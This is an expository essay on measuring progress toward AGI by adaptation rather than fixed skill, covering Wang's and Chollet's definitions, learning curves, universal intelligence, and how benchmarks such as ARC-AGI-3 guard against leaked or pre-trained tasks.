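# Measuring progress toward AGI when intelligence means adaptation

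## Intelligence as adaptation and what it asks of a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose intelligence extends beyond one kind of task. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and therefore about how to measure progress toward it. Most measurements rely on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A fixed benchmark uses the same tasks in every test and yields one score. The computer scientist Pei Wang, of Temple University, has argued since the 1990s that intelligence lies instead in how a system copes with tasks it does not yet know how to do. Finding evidence of that kind of intelligence requires a different kind of test.

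Suppose a system answers all 200 questions of a medical exam correctly, then gives the same answers a year later, unaffected by anything that happened in between. Another system plays a card game without being told the rules. It loses nineteen of its first twenty games but wins about half by the hundredth. When a rule changes, its win rate falls and then recovers. On Wang's definition, only the card player has given any evidence of intelligence, although an examiner would pass the first system and fail the second. The exam system might be brilliant, but a table of 200 stored answers would also get a perfect score.

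### Wang's definition

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence in short as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The full definition, which Wang credits to his own 1995 work, describes intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its surroundings even though it knows too little and has too few resources. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes a nearly identical version, along with Schank's blunter definition that intelligence "means getting better over time".

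In Wang's usage, knowledge is sufficient when the system already knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are sufficient when it has the time and memory to run that procedure. Long division on a calculator meets both conditions. Wang is interested in the opposite situation, which he splits into three parts. First, the system is finite, so it has to manage speed and memory that stay roughly constant. Second, it works in real time, so a new task can arrive at any moment and under some time pressure, and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes late. Third, it is open, so people may ask it or tell it anything in a form it can take in, even if the new information contradicts its beliefs or the new job lies outside its skills. Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, take openness to mean that nobody should specify the content of the test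 tasks before the developers have built the system.

Wang's condition that a system's knowledge and resources be "insufficient" is stronger than requiring them to be "limited". He credits Herbert Simon's bounded rationality, the idea that people choose reasonably within limits of information and time, as an influence. But a system with limited knowledge can accept only the tasks it can handle, and Wang's condition rules that strategy out. One might object that if the system completed a task, its knowledge and resources must have been sufficient. Wang answers that "insufficient" refers to the moment the system starts the task. It also describes the system's overall situation rather than every task, so the system may still face simple tasks that don't require intelligence.

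Adaptation, the other half of the definition, means using past experience to predict future situations and using bounded resources to meet unbounded demands. Wang limits the term to changes that happen within one system's lifetime and depend on that system's experience, which excludes the evolution of a species. Wang also defines adaptation by the attempt rather than the result, so a system that adjusts to its past is still adaptive if the future turns out differently, even though the adjustment may make things worse.

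That last restriction makes it hard to design a test, since a tester mostly sees results. Wang's text contains a partial solution. He holds that intelligence beats fixed behaviour only in an environment that changes, though not too fast or too radically. In a static world a fixed routine is simpler and more efficient, and in chaos nothing works. A useful test therefore needs an environment with moderate change, where earlier experience helps with later tasks. Failure to improve in that environment counts against the system, but a tester can conclude very little from a flat score in a static or chaotic one.

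Researchers disagree about how widely the definition is accepted. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks it among the closest to a consensus, which seems generous, since Wang wrote in 2019 that he did not expect a consensus soon and cited a survey with hundreds of competing definitions. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls it the most important definition so far and paraphrases its concern as "autonomous handling of novelty". He still finds "adaptation" too loose, since sand also adapts to the shape of a bucket. He would add that someone must be able to constrain the adaptation at will, for instance by asking for clean dishes before noon, or with none broken. This addition should suit testers, because most of their work is imposing such goals. Another reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, would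 give success at tasks a slightly larger role.

Wang disagrees more deeply with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and think the definition should not include resource limits. On their view, a system that needs a million times more computing than its rival is no less intelligent for it. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people do not usually regard trying every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem.

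### Skill, and where it came from

A fixed score measures skill, which is how well a system does a given task at a given moment, regardless of how it acquired that skill. How the skill was acquired matters especially for language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. They learn through training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using a stock of examples. A language model that answers an exam question correctly gets the same mark whether it met that question and its answer in training, met thousands of similar ones, or worked the answer out from principles it learned in another context.

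Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished what a system can do from what it can learn to do. He argued that once testers choose a set of problems, someone can design a system that does well on those problems and can do nothing else. Human IQ tests partly avoid this difficulty because infants, unlike computer systems, start with similar innate abilities. A child who solves more problems at a given age has therefore probably learned better.

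Xu and Ren describe a related risk. Once developers test and debug a system on a problem, they can put their own experience of that problem into the program, in which case a human has solved it. This can happen without any intent to cheat. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, an essay from DeepLearning.AI, points out that teams end up tuning their models to published test sets at least indirectly.

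Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, put the distinction into symbols. Let S(t) be a system's problem-solving score at time t. Its average rate of improvement since an earlier time t₀ is

(S(t) − S(t₀)) / (t − t₀),

and S′(t) is the value that this rate approaches as the interval shrinks. A conventional program has S′(t) = 0, because it returns to the same initial state after every run. Ordinary machine learning has a positive S′(t) that falls to zero as training finishes and the skill levels off. An adaptive system, in Wang's sketch, keeps S′(t) at a roughly constant value. He calls S(t) skill or expertise, and thinks that S′(t) comes closer to what people mean by intelligence.

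If one system scores 90 on both day 0 and day 10 while another improves from 20 to 60, an exam on day 10 puts the first ahead by 30 points. But the second has gained an average of 4 points a day, while the first has not improved. Calculating those gains requires the starting scores as well as the final ones.

The sketch oversimplifies in two places. A score capped at 100 cannot rise at a constant rate forever, so a constant S′(t) only makes sense as a claim about a system's continuing ability to pick up new skills, not about its curve on any one benchmark. The sketch also has no clear place for in-context learning, in which a model learns from its input while its weights stay unchanged. When the input contains worked examples or a record of the model's own failed moves, the next attempt goes better, and the score rises within the session. Clearing the input returns the model to its initial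 state, which is how Wang describes a conventional program. Whether such a model adapts therefore depends on where one run ends and the next begins, and a tester has to fix that in advance.

### Why Wang doubts that one test can settle the matter

Wang (2010), in *The Evaluation of AGI Systems*, surveyed the evaluation methods of AGI research and argued for combining theoretical analysis of a model's assumptions and implications with empirical comparison to human intelligence. His 2019 discussion of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent, illustrates the theoretical part. AIXI assumes infinite computing resources, which rules it out under Wang's definition of intelligence without any experiment. An outsider can do much less analysis of this kind on a commercial model whose developer keeps the design and training data private, so the evaluation has to rely almost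 entirely on comparison with humans.

Comparing machines with people can also mislead. By 2022 Wang was arguing that different forms of intelligence are alike in how behaviour depends on experience, though the experience and the behaviour themselves may differ completely. He wrote that it would be pointless to give human problems to a robot with entirely different sensors. The most important thing to measure is how the score changes with experience. On this view, the fairest comparison is probably between people and a machine that all start as novices.

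In the 2022 paper, Wang also argued against a single decisive test. He defines intelligence as a general ability to acquire skills, but every practical test has to use particular problems, and whoever selects them introduces a bias. He made this complaint about ARC, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, even though he thought Chollet's definition of intelligence overlapped with his own. Because ARC is entirely visual, it was a poor fit for NARS, the reasoning system Wang has designed around his definition. He concluded that each test contributes evidence but none is conclusive.

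He is also wary of measuring intelligence with a single number. One system can be more intelligent than another even if intelligence has no natural unit, and some pairs of systems may not be comparable. He accepts at most a rank, the percentage of rival systems that a given system beats, which changes whenever the rivals change. In 2006 he had advised measuring two quantities, "the scope and speed of adaptation".

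In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, Wang (2007) also doubts that there will be a final verdict. Different definitions of AGI lead to different measurements, and researchers have not agreed on a definition, so he treats announcements that AGI has arrived as personal opinions. He adds that people often credit a system with a capability after seeing one instance of it, which is far from proficiency in most cases.

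Some of the confusion comes from the word "general", for which he lists four readings. A general system might be able to solve all problems, all problems that humans can solve, or all computable problems, or it might be able to *try* any problem that someone can represent to it. He links language models with the second reading and NARS with the fourth. A broad exam suits the second reading well but is a poor guide to the fourth, where what matters is how a system behaves when it has no ready solution. His scepticism also applies to his own definition, because someone who uses "AGI" to mean a machine that can do most human jobs has no reason to accept a test of adaptation as decisive.

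### Four requirements for a test

A test of adaptation should meet four requirements, which are inferred from Wang's definition. Wang did not propose them as a test himself.

1. Nobody prepared the system for the tasks.
2. The system has limited data, time and memory.
3. Its performance improves through its own experience.
4. What it learns lasts, and it revises what has become false.

Openness and insufficient knowledge lead to the first requirement, that the tasks be new to both the developers and the system. If the developers knew the tasks, or if training included close copies of them, the system may have had sufficient knowledge from the start, in which case the test measures skill. Some preparation is unavoidable, because a system with nothing built in could not take in the task. NARS, for example, starts with a grammar, inference rules and control routines. Wang wants these to be independent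 of any particular domain, so a tester has to ask how specific the preparation was, which is usually a matter of degree.

Because the system must be finite and work in real time, its data, time and memory are limited. Thórisson counts information, planning time, sensing time and reasoning time among the resources that may run short. Without such limits, a system could try every possible action until one worked, and its success would be weak evidence of adaptation.

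Within the lifetime of a single system, adaptation is improvement through experience. Showing that a system has adapted requires at least one measurement before the experience and one after, and some assurance that nothing else produced the gain. If an engineer rewrites the program between two attempts, the score may rise even though the system has not adapted. Likewise, if the harness (the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its history and carries out its actions) contains hints about a game, some of the improvement is due to the person who wrote them.

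The fourth requirement comes from Wang's remark that the environment changes constantly, so new information may challenge any belief the system holds. A card player that keeps following an abolished rule fails, even though its learning lasted. A finite memory also has to drop things, which is why NARS has a forgetting mechanism. The tester should therefore check whether the system keeps what is still useful, not whether it remembers everything. A model that loses its gains when the session ends fails this requirement, even if it meets the other three.

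The list is looser than the definition in one respect. A test can satisfy all four requirements while presenting its tasks one at a time, but Wang's notion of real-time operation includes tasks that arrive while the system is still busy with others, so that it has to divide its resources among them.

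## Turning the definition into measurable quantities

Improvement through experience is the easiest of these requirements to measure, because researchers already have a standard way to plot it, the learning curve. It shows how well a learner performs an action against how often it has done so, or more broadly against how much experience it has had. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), several fields discovered these curves independently and gave them different names, and the curves of machines look much like those of animals and telegraph operators.

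### Reading a learning curve

A curve's starting level is the performance before any experience of the task. Its slope is the improvement per unit of experience, and its final level is the performance when improvement stops or the test ends. The card player in the earlier example won 5% of its first twenty games and about half by the hundredth, so its win rate rose by roughly half a percentage point per game.

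The area under the curve adds up performance over the whole period, so it also reflects the learner's low scores while learning. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare an agent that soon earns 0.9 points in every round with an explorer that earns 0.2 points a round for 80 rounds and 1.0 from then on. After 100 rounds, the steady agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36. The totals are equal at round 640, and by round 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. A tester who compares areas can therefore reverse the ranking by running the test for longer.

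Measured learning speed depends on the type of curve that the tester fits. *EvaLearn* (2025) gives language models a sequence of problems, fits a straight line to their accuracy at each position, and uses the slope as the learning speed. A straight line can't distinguish a model that improves steadily from one that jumps early and then stalls. *EdgeBench* (2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve described by three numbers: the score ceiling, the time taken to reach half of it, and how sharply the progress is concentrated. But its curves record the best score so far, which can't fall, so they would not show an agent losing what it had learned.

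Testers also have to choose the unit of experience, which could be games, examples, hours or money. Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, studied how language models improve at chess, Go and Hex over 20 rounds. In the harder of two chess conditions, a model played 16 training games per round against the chess program Stockfish. It then used the records and feedback to revise a store of notes, strategies and small programs. The model's weights stayed frozen and every game began with an empty context, so only the store carried anything forward. The researchers scored each version on 12 other games, whose records the model never saw. They define "plasticity" as

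(S(T) − S(0)) / C(T),

where S(T) is the score after T rounds and C(T) is the cost of all the learning up to that point. This ratio keeps falling once a model stops improving, so their main figure uses the cost at which a fitted curve has completed 90% of its rise.

On the hard chess games, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from near zero to 36.9%. Their gains were about equal, though Fable 5's final score was twice as high. Across the three board games, Fable 5 again reached the highest level, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, compared with 57 for Fable 5. These per-dollar figures depend on what the companies charge. The experiment did not separate the benefit of the games from that of the extra computing used to revise the store.

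These numbers don't show why Fable 5 started at 37.5%. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie argued that there is no general learning curve, because everything depends on the learner's prior experience. If he was right, testers can compare two systems' slopes only after accounting for each system's prior experience.

### Chollet's formula

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can reach any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He therefore equates intelligence with how efficiently a system turns its priors (what it knows or has built in beforehand) and its experience into new skills at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty.

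In his set-up, a system trains on a task and produces a skill program, which is a frozen procedure for that task. The tester then runs the program on new situations without any further help from the system. The formula for the system's intelligence is

I(IS, scope) = Avg over T in scope of { ω(T) · θ(T) · Σ over C of [ Pr(C) · GD(IS, T, C) / (P(IS, T) + E(IS, T, C)) ] }

- IS is the system under test. The scope is the set of tasks T that have some value to the tester and that the system can learn to solve.
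- θ(T) is the skill threshold, the score at which the tester regards the task as solved.
- ω(T) is the value that the tester places on reaching that threshold. It also puts different tasks on a common scale.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum covers only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so an unreliable learner earns less.
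- GD is generalization difficulty, P is priors and E is experience.

Chollet also gives a version that replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

The definitions of GD, P and E rest on algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces a string of data s on a fixed general-purpose computer, and H(s | r) is that length when the program may use r for free. Let Sol be the shortest program that reaches the threshold, TrainSol the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and IS₀ the system before training. Then

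GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

E = Σ over t of [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

where ISₜ is the system at training step t and dataₜ is what it receives at that step.

Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing given the untrained system and the simplest rule that fits the training situations. Chollet's wording describes the share "explained by" those two things, but his formula gives the unexplained share. In one of his examples, the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The rule "true if greater than zero" fits both, but it fails on a new point at −0.1 labeled "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the simplest rule had also worked on the new point, the difficulty would have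 been zero and the task would not have tested adaptation.

Priors are the share of the solution that the untrained system already contains. Only relevant information counts, so knowing a lot about other subjects adds almost nothing to a system's priors.

Experience is the relevant information that is new to the system at each step. If a fast learner masters a task in the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, the remaining ninety add nothing to its experience. If a slow learner needs all hundred steps, they all count toward its experience, and information it has to receive repeatedly counts each time.

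The formula fits Wang's view that knowing a solution in advance is different from finding one, but it covers his other conditions less completely. It includes no limit on computing or time, although Chollet lists both as possible additions. For simplicity, Chollet also assumes the system starts every task with only its built-in priors, so the formula cannot measure whether learning lasts from one task to the next. He says the set-up could be extended to lifelong learning.

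### A version that can be computed

Chollet summarises the contribution of each task as

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

A tester who can find numerical stand-ins for these four quantities can calculate it. In an example with invented numbers, systems A and B both reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. System A starts with 80% of the information it needs but has to receive the remaining 20% twice. System B starts with 10% and absorbs the other 90% the first time.

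| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Final skill | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Priors | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Score if only experience counts | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| Score if priors count too | 0.375 | 0.45 |

A and B would tie on an exam at the end. A tester who counted only experience would prefer A, which needed less than half as much as B. Counting priors as well puts B ahead. Chollet's full formula would widen B's lead because it measures difficulty relative to the untrained system. Since A starts with 80% of the solution, its difficulty can be at most 0.2, which cuts its score to 0.15 or less. Priors lower a system's score by both reducing the numerator and increasing the denominator.

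Chollet thinks it is impractical to put a number on everything a system knows, so he recommends a simpler method for actual tests. The tester should choose systems with similar priors, give them the same tasks, and set a threshold that all of them can reach. The most intelligent system is the one that needs the least experience on average to reach it. This only requires counting examples or actions. RHAE, the score used in the game-based test ARC-AGI-3, applies the same idea by comparing the number of moves a system makes with the number made by people.

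In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose measuring only how fast a system learns new skills. They want to replace AGI as a goal with systems that can learn to surpass people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They argue that testing skills one by one is hopeless because the list of possible skills is endless, but that speed of adaptation can be measured. They consider Chollet's definition the closest to their own but object to his use of human intelligence as the benchmark, because they think people are specialists who mistake their own range for generality.

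The two proposals also treat priors in opposite ways. Goldfeder and colleagues expect strong assumptions about the world to make adaptation faster, so they favour systems that first learn a lot of generic knowledge. In the invented example, their metric would rank A higher if both systems took in information at the same rate. That ranking makes sense for a company that needs a job done quickly, but it's a poor guide to adaptation in Wang's sense, because a system that had already practised a near copy of the task would look fastest.

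Their proposal does not specify a unit of speed either. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of systems that learn how to learn, offers progress per training step as a unit, which a tester reads from the slope of the curve. But a step can contain very different amounts of data in different systems, so testers would still have to state how much data each step contains.

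### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure starts from success rather than learning. An agent exchanges signals with an environment, which sends back observations and rewards. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of length halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

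The weighting favours agents that do well across many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher by doing slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

Legg and Hutter's definition omits Wang's requirement that the system be finite. Their agent can be any rule that turns its complete history into a next action, with no limit on memory or computing. The definition also omits his real-time condition, because the agent and environment take turns and the environment waits however long the agent takes to act. It partly keeps his openness condition, since the agent does not know which environment it faces. The two definitions differ most on AIXI, which Wang's excludes and Legg and Hutter's gives the highest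 possible score.

Legg and Hutter leave resource limits out of their definition because they consider them "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, the definition need not mention them, and if they are not, it would be odd to deny that a vastly more powerful machine was intelligent. The first half of this argument works better for a definition than for a test, because real machines can have very different limits, and a tester who ignores the difference may mistake greater resources for better learning.

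Legg and Hutter point out that their measure reflects how quickly an agent learns from data, since slow learning reduces reward. But learning itself does not raise the score, so an agent that started with good routines for the simplest environments could score well while learning little more than which one it was in. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest that the tester may have to reset the agent between environments, so that it cannot "cheat" by learning how the tester generates them. Wang would count that kind of learning in the system's favour.

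### What a single curve leaves out

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argue in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* that most evaluations measure a system at one point in time and so miss its adaptation. They say a proper test of an adaptive system must cover at least its learning rate, knowledge retention, knowledge transfer and sensitivity to interference.

Testers can measure learning rate by the training time, knowledge or other resources a system needs to reach a given performance. They can measure retention by retesting the system on an old task later to see how much of the skill remains. To measure transfer, they can compare a system that trains only on task Y with one that trains on task X first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Y takes 50 hours to learn from scratch but 30 hours after 40 hours on X. Training on X saves 20 hours on Y, but the total is 70 hours,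 so training on X first is worthwhile only if the system needs to learn X as well. Transfer can also be negative, when what the system learned from X is wrong for Y.

Many machine-learning systems lose an old ability when they learn a new task, a form of interference called catastrophic forgetting. Bieger and colleagues add disturbances such as noise, distractions and parallel tasks, and suggest plotting how performance declines as the disturbance grows. Parallel tasks would also test Wang's real-time condition.

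Chollet's formula covers how fast a system learns a task and how well it generalizes within that task, but not how well it retains earlier tasks or how much tasks interfere with each other. Universal intelligence reflects learning speed only through the reward an agent collects. Testers therefore need to give a system a sequence of tasks, retest it on earlier ones, and plot a learning curve for each task.

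### Difficulty, priors and scope in practice

Generalization difficulty is the weakest term in Chollet's formula. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that it can change from near 0 to near 1 depending on the programming language. Suppose the two program lengths in the fraction are 1 and 100, which gives a difficulty of 0.01. In another language, both lengths could be greater by a million, so the fraction would be 1,000,001 / 1,000,100 and the same task would have a difficulty of almost 1. Fixing one language would remove the ambiguity, but no program can calculate these lengths in general, or even estimate them to within a fixed margin. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can serve as inspiration rather than as a literal foundation.

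Universal intelligence has the same problem, since a suitable choice of reference machine can make any software agent optimal under it (Bennett, 2025, *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*). Legg and Hutter accept that rankings can change with the machine. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machine is simple, but they offer no complete solution. Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

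Testers can replace the uncomputable lengths in several ways. The C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, uses a form of complexity that also counts a program's running time and is therefore computable. By this measure, the letter sequence "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and the less obvious "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" (next letter d) has a complexity of 14. However, the test-taker only fills in missing letters and never acts on anything.

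*Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) represents solutions as diagrams of connected steps and measures how far a new solution is from the nearest one in training, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance Ω is then converted into a difficulty of e^(10Ω). For example, a program for a Google search is 0.297 away from one that also saves the results, and 0.986 away from one that replies to a Telegram message. The second distance is a little over three times the first, but the difficulty is about a thousand times as great. The researchers chose constants such as the 10 in this formula from trends in their own experiments, so a ranking could depend heavily on that choice.

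Testers can also build tasks from known rules and hold some of the rules back from training. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) sets difficulty by how many rules, and which ones, are held back. This seems the most useful substitute, since the tester knows exactly what is new. But it has a weakness that Chollet identified in the C-Test. If one program generates all the tasks, a developer may be able to work out that program and solve all the tasks at once.

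Priors are harder still to measure for a model trained on much of the web. Even with the complete training data, nobody could compute how much of a task's solution the model already contains. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues set priors to a constant, which removes the correction that separated A from B. Chollet advises listing the priors that a test assumes and keeping them close to what people are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and space. He adds that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, a rule that would exclude today's language models if testers followed it strictly.

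A more practical substitute is to compare each model with itself. The tester measures the model before it has any experience of the task, keeps its weights frozen, and reports how much it improves with experience, as Singh and colleagues did. This controls for the model's initial ability but not for prior knowledge that helps it learn. In their study, one copy of Claude Fable 5 wrote its own chess engine and then repaired it after particular defeats, for example by adding a search for escapes from check. The repairs came from experience, but the idea of writing an engine, and much of the skill to do it, presumably came from training. Testers can reduce this advantage by inventing tasks where published knowledge is little help, though general skills such as programming will still be useful.

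The choice of tasks can decide how systems rank even if every other quantity is exact, because Chollet's formula averages over tasks that the tester selects and weights each one by a value that he calls subjective. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave this choice open, because they restrict their goal to useful tasks without defining "useful". The results from *Agent Plasticity* show how much the choice of tasks can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most efficient learner on the board games, but its average score fell from about 570 to 420 in NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game. Claude Opus 5.5, which played only NetHack, improved its score from about 2,000 to 6,000. Claude Opus 4.8 got worse at Go but improved substantially at Hex. Some of the difference between the board game and NetHack results may come from the harness, because the models played NetHack inside their companies' own coding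 tools.

No neutral set of tasks would settle this. A tester can fix the tasks and their weights before seeing any results, publish a separate curve for each task, and check whether the systems rank in the same order under other reasonable weights. Chollet also wants testers to check whether success on the benchmark predicts success on real tasks outside it. If the ranking changes with the weights, the tester can still say which system learned each task faster, but has no basis for calling either the better learner overall.

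## Choosing tasks the system was not prepared for

After a tester decides how to score the tasks, someone still has to find tasks that neither the system nor its developers are prepared for.

### Whose ignorance counts

Chollet separates the two kinds of preparation by who has already seen the test situations. In system-centric generalization, a system handles situations that are new to it. An engineer measures this by training an image classifier on some photographs and testing it on others. In developer-aware generalization, the situations are also new to the developer. If an engineer writes a program's rules by hand while studying a folder of sample images, the program has learned nothing from those images, but its score on them mostly reflects the engineer's work, so it can only be tested on other images. The two kinds of generalization are the same if the tester counts the developer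 as part of the system.

Intelligence tests for people show why the developer matters. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in such tests. Its author, Evans, had worked out a general method for solving them and written it as code, so in Chollet's view a person had solved the test.

A language model's training text may contain a puzzle and its answer even if the engineers who built the model have never seen the puzzle.

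Wang's openness condition requires that nobody specify the content of the tasks before the system exists. This usually leads to the same tests as Chollet's distinction, but not always. Chollet wrote the private part of ARC in 2019, so using it to test a system built in 2024 violates Wang's condition read literally, even if the developers knew nothing about those tasks. A Sudoku composed tomorrow would satisfy the condition for every current model, though that kind of puzzle is not new to any of them. The condition makes most sense as a rule about what developers knew of the tasks. If a task was written after the system was built, that is convenient evidence that nobody could have tailored the system to it.

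Tasks can be new to different degrees. A photograph of an unfamiliar cat is new, but in a way the developers expected. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is a familiar job, but it involves surprises they could not list in advance. The most novel tasks share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered. Chollet complains that many tests of game-playing programs involve little more novelty than the cat photograph, because they use new levels of one game from a generator that the developers know. He proposes that an independent arbiter write variants of the game, different enough that the simplest program that plays the original perfectly would not play them perfectly. A program trained on the battle game DotA 2, for example, might have to learn League of Legends, and its score would depend on how much practice it needed.

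### Private sets and their leaks

The simplest way to stop developers from preparing a system for the test tasks is to hide them. ARC began with 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and a private set of 200. A private set is fair in that every system faces the same tasks, and the organisers can run competitors' programs on it without revealing the tasks.

Every score the organisers return reveals something about the hidden tasks. According to *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some ARC competitors submitted hundreds of approaches to probe the hidden tasks and optimise for them. Suppose a hidden set has 100 tasks and a team submits 200 versions of a program, each with an even chance of solving any given task. If their successes are independent, a typical version will score about 50 and the luckiest about 64, but those extra 14 points would disappear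 on a fresh set. The paper recommends never testing an approach twice in the same world. That would stop the probing, but it would also prevent the tester from checking later whether the system still remembers what it learned there.

Hidden tasks can also lose their novelty without leaking. If they closely resemble the public ones, a developer can have a model generate millions of similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests and competitions, believes this happened, by accident or design, with the first two versions of the tests (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

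For ARC-AGI-3 the organisers therefore made the private games unlike the public ones. The public games are easier, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the private games. There are 25 public games, called environments, and 110 private ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for each private one. Half of the private games are "semi-private", meaning the Foundation uses them to test commercial models over an outside connection, which carries some risk of leaks. It reserves the other 55 for its competition and shares them with very few partners. To show how little a public score means, the Foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

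This split protects the particular games better than the format, because a company can still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same kind, and an outside tester usually can't inspect the training data. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a system failed because it couldn't adapt or because the game was badly made. The ARC Prize Foundation partly addresses this problem by testing every game on ten members of the public and keeping only the games that at least two people finish on first encounter.

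Testers can rely on dates instead of secrecy and ask about events that happened after a model's training data ends. This meets Wang's timing condition literally and protects well against memorised answers, and the news makes fresh material easy to find. But a new event seldom calls for a new skill, so correct answers are weak evidence of adaptation. A model that summarises yesterday's court ruling is using methods it learned from thousands of older rulings. Cutoff dates can also be unreliable if a company continues training after the stated date, and a model with web access may look up the answer. The questions also need replacing, since the next generation of models will have been trained on the news they cover.

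### Checking that two games really differ

Having many games doesn't help much if they are all the same game in disguise. ARC Prize Foundation used a practical check based on program length. Let L(A) and L(B) be the lengths of separate programs that solve games A and B, and let L(A, B) be the length of one program that solves both. The games are probably too alike if

L(A, B) ≤ ½ × (L(A) + L(B)).

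Suppose the separate solutions take 400 and 500 lines. Together they have 900 lines, so the limit is 450. The pair fails if someone finds a joint program of 430 lines, and passes if the best joint program has 700.

This rule is more lenient than it looks. Any program that solves both games also solves game B, so if B really needed 500 lines, the joint program would need at least 500 too, and the pair could never fail. A joint program of 430 lines is possible only if the 500-line solution was longer than necessary, perhaps because its author listed moves level by level instead of using a general rule. The check therefore catches pairs in which one general method replaces two clumsy ones, but it can miss games that have a lot in common. Suppose the two solutions share 300 lines, with 100 lines specific to A and 200 to B. The joint program has 600 lines, so the pair passes easily, but a system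 that had mastered A would already have 60% of the solution to B, which Chollet's formula would count as priors.

A stricter tester could measure that overlap directly by counting how many extra lines B requires once a program for A exists. Both versions depend on the programming language and on the skill of whoever writes the solutions. The Foundation also wants tasks to be novel in the sense of being unlike existing video games. Neither version helps much with that, because hardly anyone has written programs that solve those games.

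An experiment with a harness from Duke University suggests that the resemblance between games can be uneven. With the harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The same preparation can therefore be enough to solve some games in a set almost completely but useless on others, and an average over the set would hide this.

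### Newly written games

Game designers can keep writing new tasks, but the work is slow. The ARC-AGI-3 team often found it harder to think of new games than to program them. For *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025), Verma, Huang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules and code of 1,000 two-player games at a total cost of $1,162. The researchers then trained a program to play each game against itself, which provided an opponent. They discarded games that crashed or never ended. To make sure that a good player could win, they also discarded games in which no version of the trained program beat another more than 80% of the time, which left only 126 games.

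The language models received the rules and a list of legal moves, then played 30 matches of each game. Models that answered directly won 7% to 10% of their matches, and models that reasoned at length first won 31% to 36%. These models are now old, so the scores are less interesting than the method, which lets the researchers generate new games if the current ones leak into training data.

It is less certain how different the games are from one another. Verma and colleagues ran the games' code through a plagiarism detector, which gives 0 for no similarity and 1 for identical programs. The median game scored 0.41 against its closest match, compared with 0.72 for a collection of known plagiarism. But the detector compares the code of the games, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 check compares the code of the solutions. Ordinary chess and a version in which players try to lose their pieces would have almost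 the same code but need opposite strategies. The quality filters also narrowed the range of games. Number games rose from about 20% of the set to 37%, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because combat games are harder to program correctly.

Chollet's warning about tasks from a single generator also applies here, because a language model presumably invents games by recombining those it has read about. In High-Low Battle, one of the games kept, both players reveal a card from 1 to 9, and the higher card scores a point. Testing a model on games that it wrote is also awkward. In this study o1 had the highest win rate, though its lead over DeepSeek-R1 was within the margin of error.

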